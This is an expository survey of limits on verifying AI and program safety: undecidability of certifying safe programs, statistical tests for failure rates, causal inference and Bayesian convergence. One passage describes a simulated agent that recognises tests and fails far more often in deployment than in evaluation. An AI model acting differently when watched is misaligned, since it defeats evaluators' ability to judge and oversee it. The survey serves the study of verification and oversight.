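No procedure can certify every safe program and no unsafe one, even if it reads the programs' code. "This program never produces a forbidden output" has the same form as "this program never halts". For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first silently and produces a forbidden output if and only if the first halts. A procedure that certified exactly the safe programs would certify the second program if and only if the first never halts. Running that procedure alongside the first program would decide the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

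Suppose the claim is that a program never produces a forbidden output. If the claim is false, a computer can refute it by running the program until such an output appears. If the program accepts infinitely many inputs, the computer can run it on all of them in turn, a few steps at a time. No general procedure can verify the claim, but a computer can decide it in the limit with at most one mind change, by answering "safe" until a forbidden output appears and "unsafe" from then on.

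These results concern a whole family of programs. For any single program, one of two trivial procedures is correct: always output "safe", or always output "unsafe". But we may not have a proof of which one. For example, suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and produces a forbidden output if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or refuted that conjecture. For many other programs, a proof of safety is easy to find.

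**Finite rulebooks.** In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run. A rulebook is a finite set of rules under which every approved program has a certificate that a machine can check. The main theorem shows that if the programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, then for each of three requirements no rulebook approves exactly the programs that comply. Pérez-Acle also places each requirement in the arithmetical hierarchy, and the last column follows from these placements by the results of Gold and Putnam.

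| Requirement | Class | What a computer can do for any program |
|---|---|---|
| It never performs a forbidden action | Π₁ | refute it; decide it in the limit |
| It publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it is given | Π₂ | refute it in the limit |
| It eventually answers every request | Π₂ | refute it in the limit |

A computer can't even confirm every violation of the second requirement. If the program has published a line when given one secret but not yet when given the other, the second run may never publish it or may just be slower.

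Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook doesn't approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and is safe. Its code is only slightly longer than that of the rulebook's certificate checker.

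A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, provided the last covers only a fixed number of requests. Even then, for some programs, a checker that is never wrong must take about as long as running the program up to the time limit.

Programs whose first violation comes very late seem to be rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while a 128-step test missed none of any length. These figures exclude programs whose true status he could not establish, where one would expect to find very late violations. We can also infer little from them about programs written to deceive a gatekeeper.

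In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that a computable "judge" can accept or reject any output given the input that produced it. They ask whether a program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. No program can, because Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. This result rules out a verifier that works for every possible model, but not one that works for some models.

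Melo and colleagues, who published a closely related article in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, describe a class of models that a program can check. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. If its inputs are all L bits long, a verifier can run it on each of the 2^L possible inputs and submit every output to the judge. This is possible only in principle. A prompt of 40 characters at eight bits each allows about 2 × 10⁹⁶ inputs, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

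The limit on inputs is as important as the requirement that a model always halt, though they sometimes write as if halting were enough. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program for n steps, and produces a forbidden output if that other program has halted by then. The first program always halts, but it is safe exactly when the other never does. So if inputs can be any length, no general procedure can verify safety, even for programs that always halt.

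As a less demanding alternative, they suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing every output it rejects with a harmless one. The judge then handles only inputs that someone sends. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may never finish, so they would also limit the number of steps. The main practical difficulty, they say, is writing a judge that recognises harmful outputs.

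In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that restricting systems to finite, halting machines helps only with one system at a time. His first theorem states that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and in a feasible time. For finite systems, he relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can list all the logical sentences true in every finite structure. He infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But a developer checking one network on known hardware doesn't need such a guarantee, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that her problem is decidable. His point about time is more relevant to her, since an exhaustive check can take far too long to complete.

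He also considers systems that rewrite their own code. He models self-modification as a computable operation that turns each program into a successor, whose behaviour depends only on that of the original. He assumes that a program with no output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its successor has the same safety status. The first assumption excludes pure prohibitions, because a program with no output never violates them. However, Rice's theorem gives the same result for prohibitions whenever the operation preserves the status of some behaviours and changes that of others.

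Gumbau Mezquita's own example contradicts his conclusion that, even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next modification. In his example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification removes its answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe next" is correct for every program known to be safe. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current program is safe.

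The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. Suppose a program is safe if it answers request 0, and its successor treats request 0 as the original treated request 1. The successor is then safe only if the original answers request 1. Whether it does is a halting problem, and knowing that the original answers request 0 doesn't help us solve it.

He also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. But if every version must send its outputs through the same fixed filter, a developer can prove in advance that none will produce an output the filter blocks, however much the rest of the system changes. He discusses such filters and objects that they reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. That may be a serious drawback, but the system can still change. He grants that whether a particular deployed system will become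 unsafe is an empirical question.

### Programs built to be checked

All these impossibility proofs apply only to a verifier that must handle any program it receives. A gatekeeper can avoid this by accepting only programs in a form she can check. Pérez-Acle shows that she needs only a checkable set that includes every program she is obliged to admit and no forbidden one. "The code contains no instruction for opening a network connection" is such a test if programs have no other way to open one. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the test concerns a program's text, which can differ between programs that behave identically.

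Some existing systems work this way. The verifier for eBPF, which lets users add small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, a program's author has to find a proof that it is safe and send it with the program, so the recipient only has to check the proof.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts that are proven to have a property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. The finished system then has the property too, so nobody needs to analyse it from scratch. This works better for some properties than others. If no part can open a network connection, no combination of the parts can either. But a part that reads private files and a part that sends messages may each be harmless alone and harmful when connected.

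Such restrictions make the gatekeeper reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this effect for a crude rule that admits a model only if it contains no forbidden action anywhere, even in a part that never runs. He applied the rule to every possible model of a simple type with three, four or five states. It never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five. These models are finite and can be checked exactly, so a more careful rule could have admitted all the safe ones.

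## Hypotheses about chances, judged from random samples

Suppose an evaluator runs a system 1,000 times without a failure. This result is logically consistent with the system failing on 99 per cent of runs, because such a system has a tiny but nonzero chance of succeeding 1,000 times in a row. A random sample is usually consistent with every hypothesis about the chances that produced it. An exception is the hypothesis that the failure rate is exactly zero, which a single failure contradicts. By the definitions used so far, almost no claim about a failure rate is verifiable or refutable, although statisticians routinely test such claims.

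Genin and Kelly (2018), in *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, point out that if deduction has to be infallible, no actual scientific inference is deductive. Hempel classed explanations from statistical laws as inductive because such laws don't guarantee what will happen, but every measurement also has some random error, and even a computer's arithmetic can go wrong if a cosmic ray hits the machine. Genin and Kelly propose to count an inference as deductive if its chance of error stays below a limit set in advance, and if further data never greatly reduce the chance of drawing the same conclusion.

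### Verification with a bounded chance of error

In the statistical version of the theory, the possibilities are probability distributions instead of data streams, and a hypothesis H is a set of distributions. The inquirer draws independent samples from one unknown distribution. In the definition that Genin and Kelly use, an α-verifier for H is a rule that, at each sample size n, either announces H or draws no conclusion, and meets two conditions:

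1. If H is false, the chance of announcing H at sample size n is at most α, for every n.
2. If H is true, the chance of announcing H approaches 1 as n grows.

H is statistically verifiable if it has an α-verifier for every α above zero, and statistically refutable if its negation is statistically verifiable.

The first condition limits the chance of error at each sample size separately, which isn't enough for an evaluator who checks her results after every trial. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 per cent and she repeats an ordinary 5 per cent test after each trial, she is certain to announce at some point that the rate is higher. Under a stricter standard, the chances of error at all sample sizes must add up to at most α, and the rule must settle on H with probability one if H is true. Genin and Kelly prove that the same hypotheses are verifiable under either standard.

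### The weak topology

For a coin, the possible distributions are the biases from 0 to 1. In the series of biases 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each is half as far from 0.5 as the one before. For any fixed number of tosses, coins far enough along the series produce every possible record with nearly the same probability as a fair coin does, so no test on a sample of that size can reliably distinguish them from a fair coin.

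The weak topology extends this idea to other distributions. A sequence of distributions converges to μ if the chance of every event that the inquirer could decide by measurement converges to its chance under μ. For coins, this means that the biases converge in the ordinary sense. A hypothesis about a coin is therefore open if, whenever it is true of one bias, it is also true of all biases close enough to it.

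**Theorem (Genin and Kelly).** Under a mild condition on how the inquirer can describe her samples, a hypothesis is statistically verifiable if and only if it is open in the weak topology. It is verifiable in the limit from random samples if and only if it is a countable union of sets closed in that topology.

A hypothesis that isn't open can't be verified. If H isn't open, it is true of some distribution μ but false of distributions μ₁, μ₂, … that converge to μ. A verifier must announce H with a chance above α under μ at some sample size k. The chance of announcing H after k samples is almost the same under the later distributions, so it is also above α under some μₙ. Since H is false of μₙ, this violates the first condition. For example, "The coin is exactly fair" is refutable but not verifiable.

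For the other direction, Genin and Kelly build every open hypothesis from claims of the form "event A has a chance above b", using finite conjunctions and countable disjunctions, so they need a verifier only for these simple claims.

### Announcing that a failure rate is too high

Suppose the evaluator wants to announce "the failure rate exceeds b" if it is true, with a total chance of at most α of announcing it falsely. By Genin and Kelly's rule, she makes the announcement after n trials if the observed rate is at least b + t(n), where

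t(n) = √( ln(π²n² / 6α) / 2n ).

If the true rate is at most b, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of a false announcement after n trials is at most 6α/(π²n²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these chances add up to at most α, however often she looks. If the true rate is above b, the observed rate approaches it while t(n) shrinks to zero, so she eventually announces the claim and never withdraws it.

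The guarantee can require a very large number of trials. Suppose b is 1 per cent and α is 5 per cent. She could announce after three trials if all three failed. But if the true rate is 2 per cent, t(n) doesn't fall below the gap of one percentage point until about 136,000 trials. Her chance of announcing is roughly even at that point and rises to about 98 per cent by 160,000 trials. If the true rate is 1.1 per cent, t(n) doesn't fall below the gap, now 0.1 percentage points, until about 18.5 million trials.

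Most of this delay comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation as a fair coin produces. Rare failures vary much less. A sharper bound appears in Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for P against P^c*, who take it from Imre Csiszár. Applied to failure rates, it implies that if the true rate is at most b, the chance of observing a rate of r or more (where r is above b) is at most e^(−nD), with

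D = r ln(r/b) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − b)).

With the same allowance for error at each sample size, an observed rate of 2 per cent is now enough after about 5,300 trials.

She can do better still by betting against the claim that the rate is at most 1 per cent. She starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after every failure and multiplies it by 98/99 after every success. If her stake ever reaches 20, she announces that the rate exceeds 1 per cent. When the true rate is at most 1 per cent, the bets make no profit on average, so her stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. At a true rate of 2 per cent, her stake takes between 760 and 950 trials on average to reach 20.

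But she has tuned these bets to a rate of 2 per cent. If the true rate is between 1 and about 1.4 per cent, her stake tends to shrink and she may never make the announcement. To cover every rate above 1 per cent, she has to split her stake among many different bets. If the bet tuned to 2 per cent received a hundredth of the stake, she would need about 2,000 trials at a true rate of 2 per cent.

Ram and Ramdas use a similar division in a more general proof. They divide the allowed error α among countably many tests, each covering distributions that are close to one another. Together these form a single test that has at most an α chance of making a false announcement and is certain to make the announcement under every alternative. They prove that such a test exists whenever the hypothesis being tested is compact in the weak topology. "The failure rate is at most 1 per cent" is one such hypothesis.

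A test can sometimes separate distributions that the weak topology cannot. Suppose an instrument either always reads 0, or reads 0 half the time and 1/k otherwise, for some unknown whole number k. As k grows, the distribution of readings from the second kind of instrument converges weakly to that of the first. But if the readings are exact, the second kind has only about a 3 per cent chance of giving five zeros in a row, so five zeros are good evidence for the first. This doesn't contradict Genin and Kelly's theorem, because Genin and Kelly allow only tests that an inquirer can carry out with measurements of finite precision. Such measurements can't distinguish a reading of exactly 0 from one that is very close.

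### A low failure rate and a failure rate of zero

The hypothesis that the failure rate is below 1 per cent is open, so it is statistically verifiable. In a single test planned in advance, 299 trials without a failure are enough to verify it at α = 5 per cent. The hypothesis that the rate is below one in a million is also verifiable, but verifying it takes about three million trials without a failure.

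Data can refute the hypothesis that the failure rate is exactly zero, but cannot verify it. If the true rate is one in a million, a million trials still have about a 37 per cent chance of producing no failure. A proof by Ram and Ramdas implies that if a rule has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever announcing "exactly zero" falsely, whatever the positive rate, then it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever announcing it when it is true. This is because, for any number of trials, some positive rates are so low that the trials will almost certainly produce no failures, just as they would at a rate of zero.

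Researchers face the same difficulty when they test a null hypothesis, such as the claim that two treatments have exactly the same effect. Textbooks often tell them to retain the null hypothesis unless the data reject it. Dale (2024), in *Confirming the Null*, objects that a failure to reject a hypothesis is no reason to believe it. He distinguishes three results using a confidence region, a set of values computed from the data by a procedure that has, say, at least a 95 per cent chance of including the true value. The data confirm a hypothesis if every value in the region is consistent with it, and reject it if none is. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

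Dale proves that data can confirm a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis has a non-empty interior, meaning that it contains some value and all values close to it. An exact null hypothesis about a continuous quantity has no interior, so no data can confirm it. A researcher can instead test whether the quantity differs from the null value by less than a margin she chooses. For example, if 1 per cent of trials fail, about 9,500 trials are enough to confirm that the true failure rate is within 0.2 percentage points of 1 per cent. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

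Dale requires only that some data could support a hypothesis, which is a weaker condition than Genin and Kelly's requirement that the hypothesis would eventually gain support whenever it is true. "The failure rate is at most 1 per cent" meets Dale's condition but not theirs, because data can confirm it if the rate is well below 1 per cent, but not reliably if the rate is exactly 1 per cent.

| The failure rate is … | Statistically verifiable | Statistically refutable | Some data would confirm it |
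|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 per cent | yes | no | yes |
| below 1 per cent | yes | no | yes |
| at most 1 per cent | no | yes | yes |
| exactly zero | no | yes | no |
| a rational number | no | no | no |

Dale's theorem assumes that a confidence region always includes all values close enough to any value it contains. Without this assumption, a procedure could ignore the data and, at random, report only zero 5 per cent of the time and every possible value otherwise. Its region would still include the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, but the procedure would sometimes "confirm" that the rate is exactly zero.

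### When the samples are not independent draws from one distribution

Genin and Kelly's theorems assume that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. Under this assumption, the evaluator can statistically refute the hypothesis that "in the long run, 1 per cent of runs have an incident". When any sequence of incidents was possible, she could neither verify nor refute it in the limit.

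If the draws aren't independent, her chance of error may be much higher than α. Suppose she gives a deterministic system 100 random prompts, runs it 2,000 times on each, and treats the results as 200,000 independent trials. The system fails on exactly 1 per cent of all prompts. Under Genin and Kelly's rule with α = 5 per cent, if two or more of her prompts produce failures, she announces at the end that the failure rate exceeds 1 per cent. The chance of this error is about 26 per cent, because repeating a prompt gives her no new information about the others.

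The draws may also be independent but come from the wrong distribution. If users start asking for different things after release, a claim she verified about the test prompts may be false of the new ones. The same can happen if the system recognises tests. In Santos-Grueiro's grid simulation, Genin and Kelly's rule would have verified from the test episodes that the risk-taking agent's failure rate in tests was below 2 per cent, but the agent failed about half the time in simulated deployment. More test episodes would only have made the estimate of the failure rate in tests more precise.

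The betting rule depends less on these assumptions. Its error bound holds even if the chance of failure varies and the runs affect one another, as long as the chance at each run, given everything that happened before, is at most 1 per cent. If the evaluator's stake reaches 20, she can therefore conclude that the chance of failure exceeded 1 per cent at some run, but not that it still does.

### Is the mean a rational number?

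In 1973 the statistician Thomas Cover presented a test that decides from independent samples whether the mean of a distribution is rational, such as 2/3, or irrational, such as 1/√2. No estimate of the mean, however precise, can settle the question, because every interval contains numbers of both kinds, but the test only has to be right eventually.

Leshem (2026) explains in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that the test uses a list of all rational numbers. For a coin, the list might begin 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4. The jth check might come after j⁷ observations. At each check, the inquirer draws an interval around the average so far and finds the first number on the list that lies inside it. If that number is among the first j on the list, she conjectures that the mean equals it. Otherwise she conjectures that the mean is irrational.

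If the mean is 2/3, the shrinking intervals eventually exclude 1/2 and 1/3 but keep 2/3, so she settles on 2/3. If the mean is irrational, the intervals eventually exclude any given rational number, and the first rational number inside the current interval usually moves down the list faster than her limit of j rises. This can fail for some irrational means that lie unusually close to rational numbers early on the list. Cover proved that these exceptions form a set of total length zero, so a mean chosen uniformly at random from an interval has probability zero of being one.

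No other test could avoid exceptions. If a test had none, then for any coin with a rational bias it would return "rational" with a chance above 90 per cent at some sample size, and by continuity it would do so for all biases in a small interval around that one. Within this interval, we can choose a smaller one that excludes the first rational number on the list. We can then repeat the argument with a rational bias inside the smaller interval and a larger sample, next excluding the second number, and so on. Some bias lies in all the intervals. It is irrational, but the test returns "rational" with a chance above 90 per cent at infinitely many sample sizes. This agrees with Genin and Kelly's theorem, since the rational biases are a countable union of closed sets and the irrational ones are not.

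Leshem asks which sets of rational means a computer can recognise with only finitely many mistakes. Suppose we give each rational number an index. He proves that a computable test can recognise a set A in this way, for every rational mean, if and only if the indices of A's members form a limit-computable set, meaning that a program can settle membership by trial and error. The test uses Cover's method to find the mean's index and the trial-and-error program to decide whether that index is in the set. For example, a test can eventually decide whether the program with that index halts.

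To prove the converse, Leshem gives the test constant data. If every observation is 2/3, the mean is 2/3, so the test's successive outputs are themselves a trial-and-error computation of whether 2/3 belongs to A. The result also holds for less artificial data such as coin tosses, because a program can calculate the exact chance that the test outputs "yes" after n tosses of a coin with bias 2/3, and guess "yes" if this chance exceeds one half. Random data therefore don't enable a computer to settle any more of these questions than it could by trial and error.

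### Conclusions that reverse as the sample grows

A method that converges to the truth from random samples may first have a high chance of drawing the wrong conclusion. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, 2012) illustrates this with the question of whether the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 is exactly zero. If the mean is zero, the method must have a high chance of outputting "zero" at some sample size. At that sample size, it must also have a high chance of outputting "zero" if the mean is slightly different from zero. But "zero" is then the wrong answer, so the method must have a high chance of outputting "not zero" at larger sample sizes.

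For example, a method might output "zero" whenever the average of n observations is within n^(−1/4) of zero. If the true mean is 0.01, this method is almost certain to output "zero" after 10,000 observations and almost certain to output "not zero" after a billion. This change would happen in almost every sample from this distribution, so random variation doesn't explain it.

Longer series of reversals are unavoidable when each of several theories is a limiting case of the next. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson measure closeness over infinite samples, where any two different distributions are perfectly distinguishable, but their argument works if we measure closeness over a single draw instead. They apply the result to causal discovery, in which researchers infer causes from statistical dependencies without running experiments. If X and Z are independent of each other but both are associated with Y,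 a researcher may infer that both cause Y. A larger sample may reveal a weak dependence between X and Z, which removes the reason to think that X causes Y. Dependencies on further variables may then favour the conclusion that Y causes X.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that, with enough variables, a method that converges to the truth can be forced to reverse such an arrow any finite number of times. This holds both when each variable may be a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise and for networks of variables with finitely many values. The connection between X and Y may be strong throughout, so someone who acted on the wrong arrow could make a large mistake, whereas an effect missed by a randomised experiment with a large sample is probably small. In Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's simulations, four published algorithms were likely to reverse causal conclusions as the sample grew.

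They don't recommend abandoning causal discovery. As with mind changes on data streams, they prefer methods that reverse their conclusions no more than necessary. Other researchers avoid reversals by assuming that the noise isn't normally distributed, but their method yields no causal conclusion until the data depart noticeably from the normal case.

### Assumptions about causes

Experiments remove some of these difficulties, but they don't answer every causal question. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard distinguish three levels of information: what happens when we only observe, what happens when we intervene, and what would have happened to the same individual if we had acted differently.

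To see the gap between the second and third levels, suppose that half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover in a large randomised trial. Perhaps the treatment makes no difference to anyone, or perhaps 10 per cent of patients recover only if treated, another 10 per cent recover only if untreated, and the other 80 per cent are unaffected. The expected recovery rate in each group is one half under either possibility, so the trial can't distinguish them, however many patients take part. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without treatment from the same starting point, whereas an evaluator can rerun software from a saved state.

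Researchers often bridge such gaps with assumptions. Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to determine every third-level fact from experimental results is statistically verifiable, even for an inquirer who receives a sample from every possible experiment at every step. The set of experimental results that determine every third-level fact has an empty interior in the weak topology, which means that results leaving some such fact undetermined lie arbitrarily close to each result in the set. An assumption that admits only results in this set therefore can't be open.

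Experiments do determine the third level when outcomes are certain, for example. If every treated patient recovers and no untreated patient does, the treatment saves everyone. But the claim that treated patients recover with a chance of exactly 100 per cent has the same form as "the failure rate is exactly zero", so it is refutable but not verifiable.

The theorem concerns exact answers to every question at the third level, but an approximate answer to one question can be much easier to get. If 99 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 1 per cent without it, the share who recover only because of the treatment must be between 98 and 99 per cent. "The treatment saves more than 90 per cent of patients" is true whenever the recovery rate with treatment is more than 90 percentage points higher than the rate without it. That condition is open, and a randomised trial can verify it statistically.

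## Bayesian convergence compared with reliability on every stream

Many philosophers and statisticians want an inquirer to hold degrees of belief instead of giving verdicts. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution P over data streams, and updates it on what she observes. After n observations on a stream ε, her probability for a hypothesis H is

Pₙ(H) = P(H ∩ [ε|n]) / P([ε|n]).

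Bayesians can prove that an inquirer should expect her posterior for a hypothesis H to approach the truth, but their guarantee is weaker than the one learning theorists ask for. It covers only a set of data streams that has probability one according to her own prior. As Lin reads him, Peirce wanted a guarantee that covers every world the inquirer can't exclude.

### The convergence theorems

**Convergence to the truth.** If P is countably additive and H is a Borel set of data streams, then Pₙ(H) approaches 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false, except on a set of streams with P-probability zero.

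Countable additivity means that, for any countable list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. All the hypotheses classified so far are Borel sets of data streams. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, traces the theorem to Paul Lévy (1937), while Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, credit a result of this kind to Joseph Doob (1953). Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version in 1982 for hypotheses stated in a formal language that includes arithmetic. Their version requires a form of countable additivity and requires that any two possibilities differ on at least one sentence that the inquirer will eventually check.

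A short proof shows where countable additivity matters. Let r be a small margin, such as 1/8.

1. Choose a claim C that a fixed number of observations will decide, and that differs from H only on a set D with probability below r². Countable additivity ensures that such a claim exists.
2. Once the data have decided C, the posterior for H differs from C's truth value (1 or 0) by at most the posterior for D.
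3. The probability that the posterior for D ever exceeds r is at most P(D)/r, which is less than r. This is because D makes up more than a share r of the probability of each record at which its posterior first exceeds r, and these records exclude one another.
4. So, except on a set with probability below r + r², the posterior for H eventually stays within r of the truth. Repeat this for r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probabilities of the exceptional sets have a finite sum, so with probability one the stream belongs to only finitely many of them.

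David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two agents who receive the same data.

**Merging of opinions.** Suppose two agents have countably additive priors P and Q, and every event with P-probability zero also has Q-probability zero. Then, with Q-probability one, the largest difference between their posteriors over all events approaches zero as the data accumulate.

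For example, two evaluators agree that either no incident will ever occur or each run independently has a 50 per cent chance of an incident. One initially gives "no incident" a probability of 10 per cent and the other 50 per cent. After ten clean runs, their probabilities are 99.1 and 99.9 per cent.

The condition on events with probability zero is hard to satisfy. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, while another considers every bias equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the second agent's probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin is fair, this approaches one half, so the two agents' forecasts for the next toss converge. But the first agent will always assign probability 1 to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly one half, while the second will always assign it probability 0.

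### A true hypothesis with probability zero

Agents who agree may also all be wrong. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether only finitely many incidents will occur, and her prior gives each run an independent 50 per cent chance of an incident. For any N, the probability that the first k runs after N are all clean is 1/2^k, so the probability that every run after N is clean is zero. By countable additivity, the probability that incidents stop at some point is also zero. Her posterior probability that they stop remains zero even after a million clean runs.

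The Bayesian is right on every stream where incidents recur forever, but wrong on every stream where they stop. A limiting verifier settles on the truth on each stream where she fails. Her failure is consistent with the convergence theorem because her prior gives those streams a total probability of zero. Her prior still has full support, meaning that it gives every finite record a positive probability.

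She could choose a better prior that keeps half of her probability on the fair coin and divides the other half among the streams on which incidents stop. She gives 1/4 to the all-clean stream and 1/2 × 4^(−m) to each stream whose last incident is at run m. Her posterior for "only finitely many incidents" is then below one half immediately after each incident. After an incident at run n, it rises above one half once she has seen n clean runs in a row.

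If she says "true" whenever her posterior is above one half and "false" otherwise, she verifies the claim in the limit. If incidents stop, her posterior approaches 1, and if they recur forever, she says "false" after each one. So a Bayesian can do as well as a limiting verifier here, but she can't use the convergence theorem to choose her prior, since the theorem also holds for the fair-coin prior.

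No prior would let her decide the claim in the limit, because no method can decide it. With the new prior, she fails if incidents occur at runs 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. Each incident comes just after her posterior has risen above one half, so she never stops changing her mind. Before the first run, she was certain that this would not happen.

### Putnam's diagonal argument and Kelly's criticism

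Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap uses a stream that defeats an agent in a similar way. Carnap's measures of confirmation work like priors, and a program can compute their forecasts. Putnam thought that if the data follow a computable rule, a good method should eventually give each next observation a probability above one half. In a simplified version of his argument, we calculate at each step the agent's probability that the next observation will be 1. We then make that observation 1 if the probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

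The agent never assigns a probability above one half to the observation that comes next on this stream. Yet the stream follows a computable rule, because the agent's forecasts are computable and the procedure just described computes each observation from them.

For example, Carnap considered a measure that gives the forecast (k + 1)/(n + 2). Against this rule, the construction produces the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The pattern is obvious, but even after a million alternations, an agent who follows the rule gives the next observation a probability of at most one half.

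The argument applies to every computable forecasting rule, so replacing Carnap's measure with another computable one only changes which pattern the agent misses. Putnam thought scientists could do better by considering new hypotheses when someone proposes them. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn later formalised this idea for Bayesians. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their proposal loses the guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, and offers a revised method that keeps a version of that guarantee.

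Putnam's stream also falls outside the convergence theorem, because it has probability zero. Each observation has a probability of at most one half, so the first n together have a probability of at most 2^(−n). In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Kelly objects that the prior itself determines on which streams a Bayesian can fail without contradicting the theorem. There may even be uncountably many such streams. A learning theorist also restricts the possibilities, but she states the restriction in her background assumptions K and requires success on every stream in K.

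Brian Skyrms gave a Bayesian answer in 1984, which Zaffora Blando quotes. He said that an agent shouldn't ask why she should believe that the true stream lies outside a set of probability zero, because the probability is her own degree of belief. This seems right for someone who already holds the prior, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a prior or to an auditor judging another person's method.

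Kelly blames countable additivity. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) quotes a 1994 passage in which Juhl and Kelly call it "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" that philosophers should scrutinise. The axiom commits an evaluator to an opinion about when the first incident will come. Her probability that it comes after run N must shrink to zero as N grows. So for some N, she must be 99 per cent sure, before seeing any data, that the first incident will come by run N or never. This is a weaker form of the assumption that any incident will come within 1,000 runs.

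Under the prior that mixes a fair coin with streams on which incidents stop, she must be over 99.9 per cent sure, before the first run, of the claim that incidents will eventually stop if and only if runs 11 to 20 are all clean.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) turned this worry into an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Belot measures the size of a set of streams by topology instead of by anyone's prior. A set is meagre, or topologically small, if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. If a set's complement is meagre, the set is topologically large and its members are called typical.

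Meagreness is easier to check with a game in which two players take turns forever, each adding a finite string of observations to a shared record. A set of streams is meagre exactly when the second player can ensure that the finished stream lies outside it, whatever the first player does.

The set of streams on which the evaluator with the mixed prior eventually stops changing her mind is meagre. This is because, on every turn, the second player can double the length of the record with clean runs and then add an incident, which pushes the evaluator's posterior above one half and then back below it. The evaluator therefore fails on a topologically large set of streams, to which her prior gives probability zero.

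Belot proves this more generally. He calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis that no finite record can settle if every finite record can be extended to bring the posterior to at least one half, and can also be extended to bring it below one half. Every open-minded prior fails on a topologically large set of streams. Priors that aren't open-minded also fail on infinitely many streams, and after any finite record at least one of those streams remains possible.

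Changing the prior may not help. A Bayesian learner with the fair-coin prior sometimes fails to recognise that incidents have stopped, but only on countably many streams, which form a meagre set. With the mixed prior, the learner succeeds on all of those streams but fails on a topologically large set of others.

Belot accepts that other methods fail just as widely on these problems. He objects that a Bayesian must be certain that she will succeed. An ordinary inquirer can adopt a method and still think that it might fail. According to Belot, a Bayesian who doubted her method in this way would be incoherent, so her theory makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

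Zaffora Blando shows that, for a prior with full support, how widely the posteriors converge to the truth about a claim depends on the claim's place in the Borel hierarchy. If finite data can decide the claim, they converge on every stream. If the claim is decidable in the limit, they converge on a topologically large set of streams. But for some claims at the next level, which includes "only finitely many incidents", they converge only on a meagre (topologically small) set.

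Success on a topologically large set of streams is still weaker than reliability. "No incident will ever occur" is decidable in the limit, and an agent with the fair-coin prior fails on only one stream, but that is the all-clean stream, the only one on which the claim is true. The agent has the same defect as the sceptical ornithologist, and on that stream it is also certain of the falsehood that an incident will occur.

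Statisticians had used these notions of size before Belot. In the 1960s David Freedman studied agents who try to learn the chances behind repeated independent trials. If the trials have finitely many possible outcomes, any full-support prior almost surely leads to the true chances, whatever they are. With infinitely many outcomes, the typical full-support prior succeeds only for a meagre set of chance hypotheses, although some priors succeed for all of them.

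### Replies to Belot

Belot's conclusion depends on several premises: that success on infinite streams matters, that topological size is relevant to rational belief, that a rational agent has a single prior, and that the prior is countably additive. His critics have rejected each of these.

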